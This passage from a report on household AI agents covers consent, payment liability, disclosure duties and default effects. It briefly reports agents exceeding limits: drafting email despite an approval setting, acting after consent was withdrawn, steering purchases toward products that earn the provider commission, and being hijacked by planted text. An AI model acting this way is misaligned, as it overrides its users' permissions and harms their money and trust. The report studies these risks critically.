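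Article 14 was originally due to apply to many systems from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. According to National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the products include medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore imposes no duties. Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on certain practices and, as the European Commission explains, obligations for general-purpose models and transparency requirements.

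Even after those dates, the article will not cover the household's agent, because Annex III does not list buying groceries or paying household bills. Annex III does not list writing ordinary software either. The article would normally cover an agent that screens job applications under an employer's standing policy.

Some high-risk systems may also escape the duty. Those already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported objections to this arrangement before the amendment passed. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system released before December 2027 might remain outside it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the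 European Parliament, said the delay gave companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early. An agent's exemption may depend largely on whether regulators treat replacing its underlying model as a significant design change, since providers often replace models several times a year.

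## What a person consents to in advance

A household that stops its agent on Friday may still have to pay for what the agent bought on Thursday. Whether it agreed to that purchase depends on what it accepted when it set the policy, perhaps with one click several weeks earlier. A shop, a bank or a court could take that click to show any of three things:

- consent to the rule, under which the agent may buy the usual groceries up to $120 a week
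- consent to each action under the rule, such as buying a $38 tin of coffee
- acceptance of the risk of error, so that the household bears the loss when the agent gets something wrong

Someone can approve a rule for an AI agent without wanting every purchase that fits its wording, and can expect the agent to make mistakes without agreeing to pay for all of them. A shop that wants to keep the money from an unwanted coffee order has an interest in treating approval of the rule as agreement to the purchase and to paying for any mistake.

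### Three changes nobody planned for

The three come apart most clearly when something changes after the click.

| What changes | Consent to the rule | Consent to the action | Acceptance of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices double, so Monday's $64 basket costs $128 | Still in force, with the same $120 limit | Doubtful for coffee that now costs $18 instead of $9 | The household expected prices to move, though perhaps not this far |
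| The shop stops refunding food, and the agent accepts the new terms at checkout | The rule does not mention terms of sale | The household wanted the groceries but never saw the terms | Each mistake now costs more, because nothing can go back |
| The provider gives the agent a tool for paying in instalments | The wording allows groceries on credit if the total stays under $120 | Very doubtful, because the household never considered borrowing | The household accepted the risk of a wrong basket, but not of a missed repayment |

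The spending limit caps the loss from the price rise but does little about the other two changes. With the new tool, the provider at least knows exactly when the old permission no longer covers what the agent can do, and could ask the household again before switching the tool on. The household could also write rules that make the agent ask first about such changes, for instance when an item's price rises by more than a quarter.

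### How specific advance consent has to be

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. One can argue for a similar standard for agents. Consent makes an act permissible because a person has decided to allow it, and people can only decide about things they have some idea of. The household had no idea of instalments when it set the rule, so it decided nothing about them. Because nobody foresees everything, the household must also be able to withdraw its permission if the facts turn out differently from what it expected.

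*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, who saw a problem in existing consent mechanisms. These mechanisms treat consent as a single event, given to one service for one purpose. But an agent asked to make one restaurant booking may give the user's address to one provider, fail to get a table, and try another, leaving two companies with the address.

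The usual reply is that people validly give human agents very general authority. Someone moving abroad can sign a general power of attorney, and a collector can tell a dealer to buy anything promising under $5,000. The collector hires the dealer to find paintings the collector doesn't already know about. If people had to describe each purchase in advance for their consent to be valid, they couldn't delegate this kind of work.

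This reply shows that consent needn't describe every action, but not that any general wording is enough. The dealer owes the collector loyalty, understands much of what the collector left unsaid, can telephone when in doubt, and may have to pay for losses caused by ignoring instructions. Software offers none of this by itself. General consent to an agent is therefore about as good as the safeguards that replace the dealer's duties, such as a budget, a rule for when the agent must ask, a way to undo purchases or a provider that pays for mistakes. With such safeguards in place, the household can consent without foreseeing each purchase, such as the coffee, as long as it knows what class of things the agent may buy, how much money is at risk and how the agent tends to go wrong.

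### Blanket, broad and dynamic consent

Medical researchers met the same difficulty when they began storing blood and tissue for studies that nobody had designed yet. Research ethics distinguishes three ways of asking donors:

- *Blanket consent* allows any future use, without restriction.
- *Broad consent* allows a range of future studies within stated limits, normally with an ethics committee or similar body overseeing later uses.
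- *Dynamic consent* gives donors a continuing channel, usually a website or an app, through which they hear about new studies and can change their choices.

A household that tells its agent to "do whatever you think is best" has given blanket consent. The $120 grocery rule looks like broad consent, but it has no review committee. In a well-run tissue bank, someone other than the researcher checks whether a new study fits what donors accepted. In the household, the agent buying the coffee also judges whether it is "usual", unless an automated reviewer or a person checks.

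Dynamic consent would suit the instalment tool, since the provider could describe it and wait for an answer, but it would also bring back too many prompts. Jenkins and colleagues reject asking about every decision, noting that people learned to dismiss cookie banners. They suggest that an agent ask when it departs from its expected path, and that sensitive decisions require the user to authenticate instead of clicking "yes". They leave open where to set the threshold.

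The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, presented on 11 November 2026, would write a version of this choice into consumer law. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 would make consumers choose, when they first use a purchasing agent, whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set, such as a maximum price, or none. They could change their choice at any time. Choosing to confirm none comes close to blanket consent, but the recitals state that using an agent waives no consumer rights, even under full autonomy. The Commission thus treats permission to act as separate from acceptance of the risk. The article excludes financial services, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the act enters into force.

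### Regret over an email that went as instructed

People can also feel that they never agreed to an action they asked for. In the 2026 study *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five tasks and rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
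| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first in case some detail needed adding or removing. In that student's view, agreeing to have an email sent did not mean consenting to this particular one. The researchers call regret over a competent but unauthorised action *delegation regret*.

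The email also got the lowest score for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a mediocre email. Its quality is less likely to explain the much larger increase in wanting to be asked. The researchers attribute that increase to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else, but concede that they cannot separate the two. The submission check, supposedly the task with the highest stakes, is a weak comparison because the agent only named a file and left the student to submit it.

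The students gave one-off instructions and used a test email account. None of them had a standing policy or had sent dozens of emails, after which they might have started clicking through previews without reading them. The study is good evidence that people new to agents expect to review outgoing messages before they are sent, but it provides little evidence about whether they would still want to after a month. Eight of the 20 were also surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file, so even a harmless step can fall outside what people thought they had allowed.

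### Actual and apparent authority

If the student had given the same instruction to a human assistant, the law would almost certainly have treated the email as authorised. An agent has *actual authority* under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law, if the agent reasonably believes when acting that the principal (the person the agent represents) wants the act done. The belief must rest on what the principal has communicated to the agent.

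Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts that the instructions imply and to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. If the agent knows what the principal meant by the instructions, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must read them as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.

Suppose the household sends a human shopper for "the usual groceries" with $120. If the store has only a $38 tin in place of the $9 one, a reasonable shopper would leave it or call, so buying it probably exceeds the shopper's authority even though the $120 would cover it. If prices have doubled, the shopper has to consider what the household would want now, because authority is judged at the time of purchase. Getting a store credit card does not give the shopper permission to buy the groceries on credit. Under agency law, these answers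 depend on the household's purpose, which a check of the payee and total cannot assess.

*Apparent authority* protects the shop. If the household has led the shop to believe that the shopper buys on its behalf, the household is bound by an order that the shop reasonably thinks is authorised, even one the household had privately forbidden. The household may then claim its loss from the shopper.

A principal can end an agent's actual authority at any time by telling the agent, though doing so may breach a contract between them. Apparent authority can continue after that, for as long as a third party, such as a shop, still has reason to believe the agent is authorized. A household that dismisses its shopper should therefore tell the shop as well.

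### What carries over to software

According to a comment in the Restatement, computer programs cannot be agents in this legal sense. They are instruments of their users, and a malfunction has the same legal consequences as the failure of any other instrument. On this approach, the household is worse off with software than with a human shopper, because a court need not ask whether the agent's reading of "usual" was reasonable, and there is no shopper to sue. The household may have a claim against the provider, but *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the US law firm Goodwin, treats disputes between users and the companies behind their agents as the main unresolved risk.

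Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The household therefore can't get out of the coffee purchase just because everyone was asleep. The section leaves the terms of the contract to other law, and it contains no test of whether the program did what its user wanted.

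The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, has published principles and model rules on digital assistants in consumer contracts. They also attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, but keep consumer protection in force and call for consumer control over the assistant's settings. The rules are not binding, though the Commission's Article 26 is similar.

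In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against a shopping agent made by Perplexity, an AI company, according to William Fry. The judges concluded from the evidence they had that, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the person instructing the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems.

Lawyers disagree about how new these legal problems are. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records a June 2026 meeting where some participants pointed out that the law has long dealt with automated trading, while others saw no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Both views can be right, because it is easy to attribute a purchase to the user but harder to decide when the user should be able to reverse it.

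### Who pays in the United States

Regulation E covers bank transfers and debit cards, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else initiates without *actual* authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. According to Goodwin, a consumer who gives an agent credentials to make payments is presumed to have authorised its transfers, even those beyond what the consumer intended. Regulation Z also recognises implied and apparent authority, so a charge made by an agent that exceeds its instructions arguably still counts as authorised.

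| What happened | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen card details | Unauthorised, with the household's loss usually capped at up to $500 | Unauthorised, with the loss usually capped at $50 |
| The agent buys the $38 coffee within the limit | Almost certainly authorised | Almost certainly authorised, but the household may be able to dispute the goods |
| The agent spends $134 against a $120 limit | Presumed authorised | Arguably authorised |

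The caps come from Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*. It adds that card issuers usually refund the customer first and can then pass the loss to the merchant, unless the merchant proves proper authorisation. A credit card customer can also dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In that case, Goodwin expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice. The household will probably pay for the coffee if it used a debit card, but has some chance of recovering the money if it used a credit card.

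FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* criticises Regulation E for assuming that a consumer either authorised a transaction or did not. A purchase that follows the wording of a consumer's standing instruction but defeats its purpose fits neither description well. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is uncertain how existing consumer protections apply to agent payments.

Some banks have tried to settle by contract what customers consent to when they use an agent. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes new Wells Fargo terms, effective from 24 November, under which customers use agents at their own risk and authorise every transaction an agent initiates. Under a JPMorgan Chase agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access likewise authorises everything it does. These terms treat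 the single decision to use an agent as consent to each action it takes and acceptance of every error it makes.

The practical effect of these terms is less clear than their wording. US law does not let a contract waive a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E. For the coffee purchase, the terms add little because the payment already counts as authorised. They could matter more if planted text hijacked the agent, since the household would argue that a thief had made the payment. For many households this dispute will not arise, because Chase and Citigroup do not let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials, and Charles Schwab blocks those that try to move money.

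### European and British payment rules

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), and the UK rules based on it, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The payer can consent to a series of payments, which seems to allow an agent to spend up to a standing limit. The requirement for *strong customer authentication* is harder to meet with such a limit. The payer must prove their identity with two independent elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and for online payments must know the amount and the payee. A household that lets an agent order from one shop each week, up to a maximum, doesn't know in advance what each order will cost.

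Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* outlines possible solutions. The household could authenticate once when it sets up the agent, which would then use a stored token for later payments. Or it could list the shop as a *trusted beneficiary*, which exempts later payments to that shop from authentication. Whether either arrangement is enough depends on what the household agreed to at the start.

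Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) predicts that disputes will depend on whether the user authorised the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anyone can prove it. The household would lose the coffee dispute because it authorised all three. Payment law deals with the payment, and the household is complaining about the goods, so its better remedy is to return the unopened tin under the 14-day cancellation right that usually applies to online purchases.

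Payment law is more useful when an agent breaks a limit. The Clifford Chance roundtable discussed a user who sets a maximum of £200 and an agent that finds the product for £202. If the bank or wallet held the limit, a £202 payment is outside what the user authorised, and the payment provider would normally have to refund it. If the limit existed only in the agent's instructions, the bank saw valid credentials and an ordinary purchase. Participants thought liability was fairly clear when a consumer had set a well-defined mandate in advance, but they were less confident that consumers would understand the mandates.

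The UK is slowly reforming its payment rules. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) reports that a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, found the rulebook was designed around a human approving each transaction. In July, HM Treasury asked in *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on 6 October, whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents. The government has committed to revoking the statutory authentication requirements so that the FCA can write more flexible ones, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). The apparent target for the new regime is the end of 2028, though Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* (2026) expects this might slip. Until then, firms have to use their own judgement. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI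 expectations for UK firms* reports that the regulator wants them to work out what consents exist, what an agent may do, and whether to accept its payments.

The EU is replacing PSD2, its current payment services directive. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) puts the European Parliament's final vote provisionally on 14 December 2026, with most provisions applying from late 2028 or 2029. The main change gives consumers a refund when a fraudster impersonates their bank. It would not cover an agent buying the wrong item by mistake.

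### Withdrawing consent

Suppose the household deletes the grocery rule on Friday, after its agent has passed the shopping list to a second agent that compares prices. On Saturday, the second agent places an order. Jenkins and colleagues warn of this kind of failure, in which some agents in a chain keep acting because they were not told that permission had been withdrawn.

To stop all further purchases, the household may need to contact the provider, any sub-agents, the shop and the bank. Under US law, someone a consumer has given account access generally remains authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. Under EU law, once a payer withdraws consent to a series of payments, later payments in the series count as unauthorised. The new EU rules will also require banks to offer a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw open banking permissions, but customers cannot use one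 bank's dashboard to stop a sub-agent that pays with a stored card.

Permissions that expire, such as a weekly AP2 mandate, are safer in this respect because they end even if no message gets through. Zhang and Xu (2026) go further in *Delegation Rights* and argue that people have a right to use an agent only if they can revoke its authority. On that condition, they argue, platforms should not be free to exclude a certified agent merely because it is automated.

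Withdrawing consent does not bring back data that has already been sent, and under the GDPR earlier processing remains lawful. The user can ask for erasure, and a company that erases data must tell the recipients it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A company that handles data on another's behalf may become directly liable if it exceeds its authority (Freshfields, 2026). This gives the operators of sub-agents a reason to stop when told. But a restaurant that could not offer a table has still seen the address, so the only reliable protection is for the agent to withhold the address until a restaurant has a table.

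### People who never agreed

A household that accepts an agent's terms cannot consent for anyone else. An agent that sorts email reads messages from a landlord and friends who never accepted its provider's terms. An agent that orders a birthday dinner may tell the caterer which guest has an allergy. Even within the household, one partner may have set the agent's rules for an account that both pay into.

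Jenkins and colleagues suggest group consent and negotiation between the people an agent acts for. This might work for two partners with a joint account, but it is hardly practical for everyone who emails the household. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so the family usually has no obligations to these people under it. The regulation still covers the provider, but the provider has no contact with the friend or the landlord, so it will often rely on a legal ground other than consent.

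An agent can also reveal things that nobody told it. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a pet-care assistant whose delivery schedule shows when a home is empty. A lodger there faces the same risk of burglary as the owner who set up the assistant, but had no say in setting it up.

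## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

A lodger who has no say over a household's agent can still take precautions after learning what it reveals. The household needs to find out soon enough to correct a bad rule or return an unwanted purchase. The *counterparty*, whoever is on the other side of the agent's action, such as a shop, a bank or a landlord, needs different information. Some of what a counterparty would like to know could harm the household if disclosed.

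### What the user needs at setup

For the grocery and bills policy, a useful setup screen could fit on a phone:

- The agent can read your bank transactions, past grocery orders and utility bills.
- It can change baskets and delivery times at one shop, and it does not compare prices elsewhere.
- It can spend up to $120 a week on groceries and pay any number of bills under $200 from four utility companies.
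- It can send your name, address and order to the shop. It cannot send emails.
- It will not ask before replacing an item that is out of stock, or before paying a bill with a new charge on it.
- Its authority ends on 30 June unless you renew it.

The third line shows a gap in the policy. The $200 limit applies to each bill but not to the number of bills, so the household can't tell how much the agent might spend in a month. If it allowed one bill per company, the most it could lose in four weeks would be just under $1,280, with $480 for groceries and just under $800 for bills. The household could compare that total with its bank balance. The fifth line would have warned the household about the $38 coffee.

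The second line addresses a concern in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), research by the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law. The CMA describes a hypothetical agent that manages someone's shopping and finances. One risk it lists is that the agent searches only part of the market without the customer knowing. A household that assumes its agent has compared prices may stop comparing them itself.

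Ideally, software would generate this screen from the rules it enforces, because users can have less control than a setting's label suggests. In Michael and Roesner's test of Claude's "Needs approval" setting, for example, the agent still created an email draft without asking.

### One month of records

Suppose the agent works for four weeks from Monday 1 March. It places eight grocery orders for a total of $455 and pays three bills totalling $285. It also asks about an electricity bill of $212, which the household approves. Two of the purchases are unwelcome. On the first Thursday the agent buys the $38 coffee, and later it pays a gas bill that includes $35 for a boiler repair plan. If each order takes about 40 tool calls and each bill about 10, the three kinds of record might look like this:

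| Record | What the household receives | Are the coffee and repair plan visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | About 360 entries, such as "Thursday 18:03, added speciality coffee, $38" | Yes, to anyone who reads far enough |
| Notice for each action | 11 messages, such as "Ordered groceries for $52. $4 left this week", plus the question about electricity | No, unless the notices list unusual items |
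| Monthly summary | One page: "Groceries $455 of $480. Bills $497. No limits exceeded" | No, because they are hidden in the totals |

All three records are accurate, but none is much help. A better notice would read "Ordered groceries for $52, including coffee at $38 (usually $9). The coffee can be returned until 18 March." A monthly summary could contain the same information, but it would arrive on 28 March, 24 days after the order, which is too late to return the coffee if the shop accepts returns for 14 days.

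*Message received?*, a study of bank customers by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, provides some evidence on the timing of disclosure. It used data from two large banks, including detailed records for 500,000 customers of one of them. Annual summaries had no effect on overdraft charges or balances. Signing up for text alerts or a mobile banking app reduced charges for unarranged overdrafts by 5% to 8%, and signing up for both reduced them by 24%.

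People who sign up for overdraft alerts may already be trying to avoid charges, which would make the alerts look more effective than they are. Later research on customers enrolled automatically is more convincing because those customers had not asked for help. According to Financial Capability Strategy's *Time to Act*, automatic enrolment also substantially reduced charges. An overdraft alert arrives while the customer can still move money into the account. A same-day notice about the coffee would give the household a similar chance to act, though managing an agent involves more varied problems than avoiding an overdraft.

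The full log is useful once someone has a question. It could show that the usual brand was out of stock and that the agent passed over an $11 alternative, neither of which would appear in a payment system's signed receipts. A sensible arrangement for this household would be same-day notices for anything unusual, a weekly summary of the rest, and a log kept for disputes. An agent that sorts hundreds of emails a day should not send a notice for each one, or its user will soon ignore them all.

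### What the counterparty needs to know

Suppose the household later lets its agent handle correspondence, and the agent emails the landlord to accept a new date for a repair. Before booking a plumber, the landlord would want to know that an agent wrote the message and whether the tenant has read it. A shop that knows an agent placed an order, and for whom, can resolve a dispute more easily. Identification also helps against fraud. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a website cannot distinguish an unidentified agent using a customer's valid login from a malicious bot.

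The case for telling a shop the agent's spending limit is weaker. A shop that knows the household will pay up to $120 has a reason to suggest a $119 basket, and an agent that reveals its maximum price has little room to negotiate. The shop does need proof that the order is authorised, but a wallet or bank can supply that without disclosing the limit.

Naming the user can also remove privacy they would otherwise have. Someone can read a public page about an illness without giving a name, and should not lose that option by sending an agent. For such cases, Pattison and colleagues suggest that the agent identify itself as authorised without naming the user. This works well for reading, but a shop that has to deliver groceries or collect an unpaid bill needs a name.

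Agents that identify themselves also risk being blocked. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Perplexity chose not to send a *user-agent string*, a short text that identifies software to a website. The string would have let Amazon detect and block the agent. Amazon accused Perplexity of covert access and said the agent created security risks. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents do not look at its advertising.

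The Ninth Circuit's August ruling for Perplexity depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The court left it in place in September, according to MediaPost. The ruling does not settle whether a shopping agent should identify itself. If agents had to identify themselves and platforms could block them for any reason, the rule would mainly help platforms that want customers to use the platforms' own agents.

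Pattison and colleagues therefore propose that agents identify themselves and that platforms disclose which agents they block and why. Platforms could restrict agents to prevent concrete harms such as fraud or overloaded servers, but not to protect themselves from competition. Some restrictions would probably still be allowed, since platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. The proposal is written from the consumer's perspective, and one of its authors works for an AI company, but it seems fair. If a shop secretly blocks an agent, the user may blame the agent or never learn that a better price was available.

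Few agents identified themselves reliably at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. The developers of seven published the technical details that let a website recognise their agent's traffic, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which makes impersonation much harder. The index relied on public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their developers say. It also predates the European duty to disclose.

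### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but the transparency duties in Article 50 now apply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out who must do what:

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | Design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
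| Providers | Put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployers | Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers | Label deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

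The first duty matters most for agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or buy things. If a provider cannot predict when its agent will interact with a person, it should design the agent to identify itself as AI whenever such an interaction is reasonably likely.

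The agent's email to the landlord therefore needs a disclosure, such as a label at the top. No disclosure is needed if the tenant properly reviews the draft and sends it, but the mere possibility of review is not enough. An order that goes from the agent to the shop's computers without reaching a person doesn't need one either. The duty always falls on the provider, so the household does not have to write the label.

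According to the guidelines, an agent must also disclose whom it acts for. Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, so a provider could challenge the added requirement. Article 50 does not require an agent to reveal its budget.

Providers need not disclose what is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but an agent that writes to the general public does not. Neither a sentence in the terms and conditions nor calling the software an "assistant" is sufficient by itself. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, although the Commission expects reminders where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in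 control of them. It also warns that too many notices lead to "banner blindness".

Agents should also identify themselves as AI to their own users at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting. This adds little for a household that set up the agent and already knows it is software. The household lacks the price of the coffee, which an AI label does not provide.

Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

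The British approach depends more on context. The Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), advises businesses to disclose that customers are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect the customers' decisions. This covers a shop's refund agent, for example, but does not create a general duty for a household's agent to identify itself to the shop.

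### Commissions, preferred sellers and changed settings

The provider may have its own reasons to prefer the $38 coffee. The CMA warns in its research that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people toward products that are more profitable but suit them less. Personalisation could make this harder to detect, because each customer gets a different recommendation. A household with a standing policy is especially exposed because it sees only the finished basket, not the products the agent rejected.

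The CMA was looking ahead at a technology it described as early and mostly confined to limited tasks, and it did not measure how often agents favour their providers. But if a coffee company pays the provider 5% of sales, the provider has an incentive for its agent to choose the $38 tin, which earns the provider $1.90, over a similar $11 tin from a company that pays no commission.

The CMA's guidance gives the example of a business that uses an agent to find customers the cheapest deals. The business should prominently disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranked the results and any links with suppliers. The business is responsible for the agent's conduct as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

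These disclosures work best when someone is about to choose between offers. A family that delegated its shopping to avoid comparing tins of coffee is unlikely to start comparing them because of a notice about commissions. The provider would protect the family better by excluding commissions from the ranking, or by making the agent ask before buying from any seller that pays the provider. Disclosure would still help regulators and journalists check whether the provider keeps any such promise.

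Changes to settings also need a notice, sent before the change takes effect. For the instalment tool, the notice should list the additional purchases that could go ahead without the family's approval. If it announced only "improved payment options", the family would have to discover the difference on a bank statement.

### Whether disclosure changes what people do

Legal scholars have argued for years about whether such notices are worth requiring. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, reviewed studies of loan terms, medical consent, contract small print and other required disclosures, and concluded that they regularly fail to inform people or improve their decisions. A disclosure works only if lawmakers pick the right information, companies present it properly, and people read, understand and use it, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider think rarely happens.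 They also argue that disclosure does harm when lawmakers adopt it in place of better regulation. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

Part of their explanation is that people dislike making decisions and avoid them when they can. This is especially relevant to agents, because people delegate tasks to have fewer decisions to make. When a provider responds to every risk with another page of information, it asks users to take back work they paid to delegate.

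The business law professor Eric Orts replied in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that the critique goes too far. Orts pointed to energy labels, fuel economy figures and company accounts, and argued that having to publish information can lead a company to examine and improve its conduct, even if few customers read it. Orts also argued that the long terms people accept online should not count as failures of mandated disclosure, since companies write much of that text to protect themselves. The essay offers plausible examples but little measurement of their effects.

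Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepted more of the critique. A typical American mortgage closing involves 49 disclosure documents, and each new disclosure takes attention from the others. But Bubb argued that the evidence mainly counts against disclosures meant to support careful deliberation. Simpler disclosures that prompt a quick response may work, though they have their own problems. Bubb wanted regulators to test each disclosure instead of presuming that all fail.

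The overdraft research supports Bubb's position. Summaries and alerts both concerned customers' own bank accounts, but only the alerts reduced the charges customers paid, and by just 24%. Notices from an agent could therefore reduce the harm from a badly written rule, but they would be a poor substitute for a spending limit.

A disclosure is useful if the recipient can still act differently because of it. Many common statements don't meet this standard and mainly give the company a defence when someone complains. The table compares some of them with more useful versions.

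| Mainly shifts blame | Helps someone act |
|---|---|
| "The agent can make mistakes. You are responsible for checking its purchases." | "Bought coffee at $38 instead of $9. Return it by 18 March." |
| "We may receive commission from our partners." | "This coffee earns us $1.90. A similar tin costs $11 and earns us nothing. Swap it?" |
| "We may change your settings at any time." | "The agent will soon be able to pay in instalments. It will not do so unless you turn this on." |
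| "This message may contain AI-generated content." | "An AI agent sent this for your tenant, who has not read it. Call to confirm before booking the plumber." |

The household could use a full log to prove that the agent ignored a limit, but the provider could point to entry 212 and argue that the family knew about the coffee all along. Regulators could block that argument by not treating access to a log as notice of its contents. A provider that wanted to rely on the household's knowledge would then have to send a message that someone could reasonably be expected to read.

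## What behavioural economics has found about defaults

A notice about a new setting helps only if someone acts on it, and many people leave settings as they find them. A *default* is what happens if a person makes no choice. The *default effect* is how much making an option the default changes the number of people who end up with it. Economists have measured it most thoroughly in workplace pensions, where employers record what each employee did and when.

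### Automatic enrolment in pensions

In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied a large US company that changed how new employees joined its 401(k) retirement savings plan. Until April 1998, employees joined only if they signed up. After that, the company enrolled new hires unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. Among employees with 3 to 15 months' service, 37% took part under the old rule and 86% under the new one.

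The default also affected how much people saved. Most automatically enrolled employees kept the 3% rate, which few earlier recruits had chosen. After a year's service, the company added 50 cents to every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of pay. Someone earning $40,000 who stayed at 3% instead of moving to 6% would miss $600 a year in employer contributions. Automatic enrolment helped people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but it probably lowered saving among some who would have signed up at a higher rate.

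Later research found the same inertia at other companies. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports that about three quarters of automatically enrolled savers at first kept both the default contribution rate and the default investments. When the default rate was 2% or 3%, the median employee typically took more than two years to leave it.

### Consent to organ donation and actual donations

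In the most famous study of defaults, *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. In this hypothetical choice, then, the opt-in default seems to have held back many people who were willing to donate.

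Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent rates for organ donation across European countries. In opt-in countries, between 4.25% (Denmark) and 27.5% (the Netherlands) of people had consented. In countries that presumed consent, the rates ranged from 85.9% to 99.98%. Writers often misread these numbers. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, criticises the behavioural economist Dan Ariely for presenting them as the share of people willing to donate. In an opt-out country, the figure counts everyone who has not objected, including people who have never thought about it.

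The difference in actual donations was far smaller. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. This estimate could partly reflect differences between health systems that the adjustment missed. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospital services that recover organs.

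Registration seems to matter when a potential donor dies. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where recovery rates among medically suitable, brain-dead patients were 33 to 44 percentage points higher if the patient had registered. But those patients had signed up themselves, and their families may have been more favourable to donation anyway. Families might give less weight to a registration that the law presumes than to one the patient chose.

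### The average effect and how much it varies

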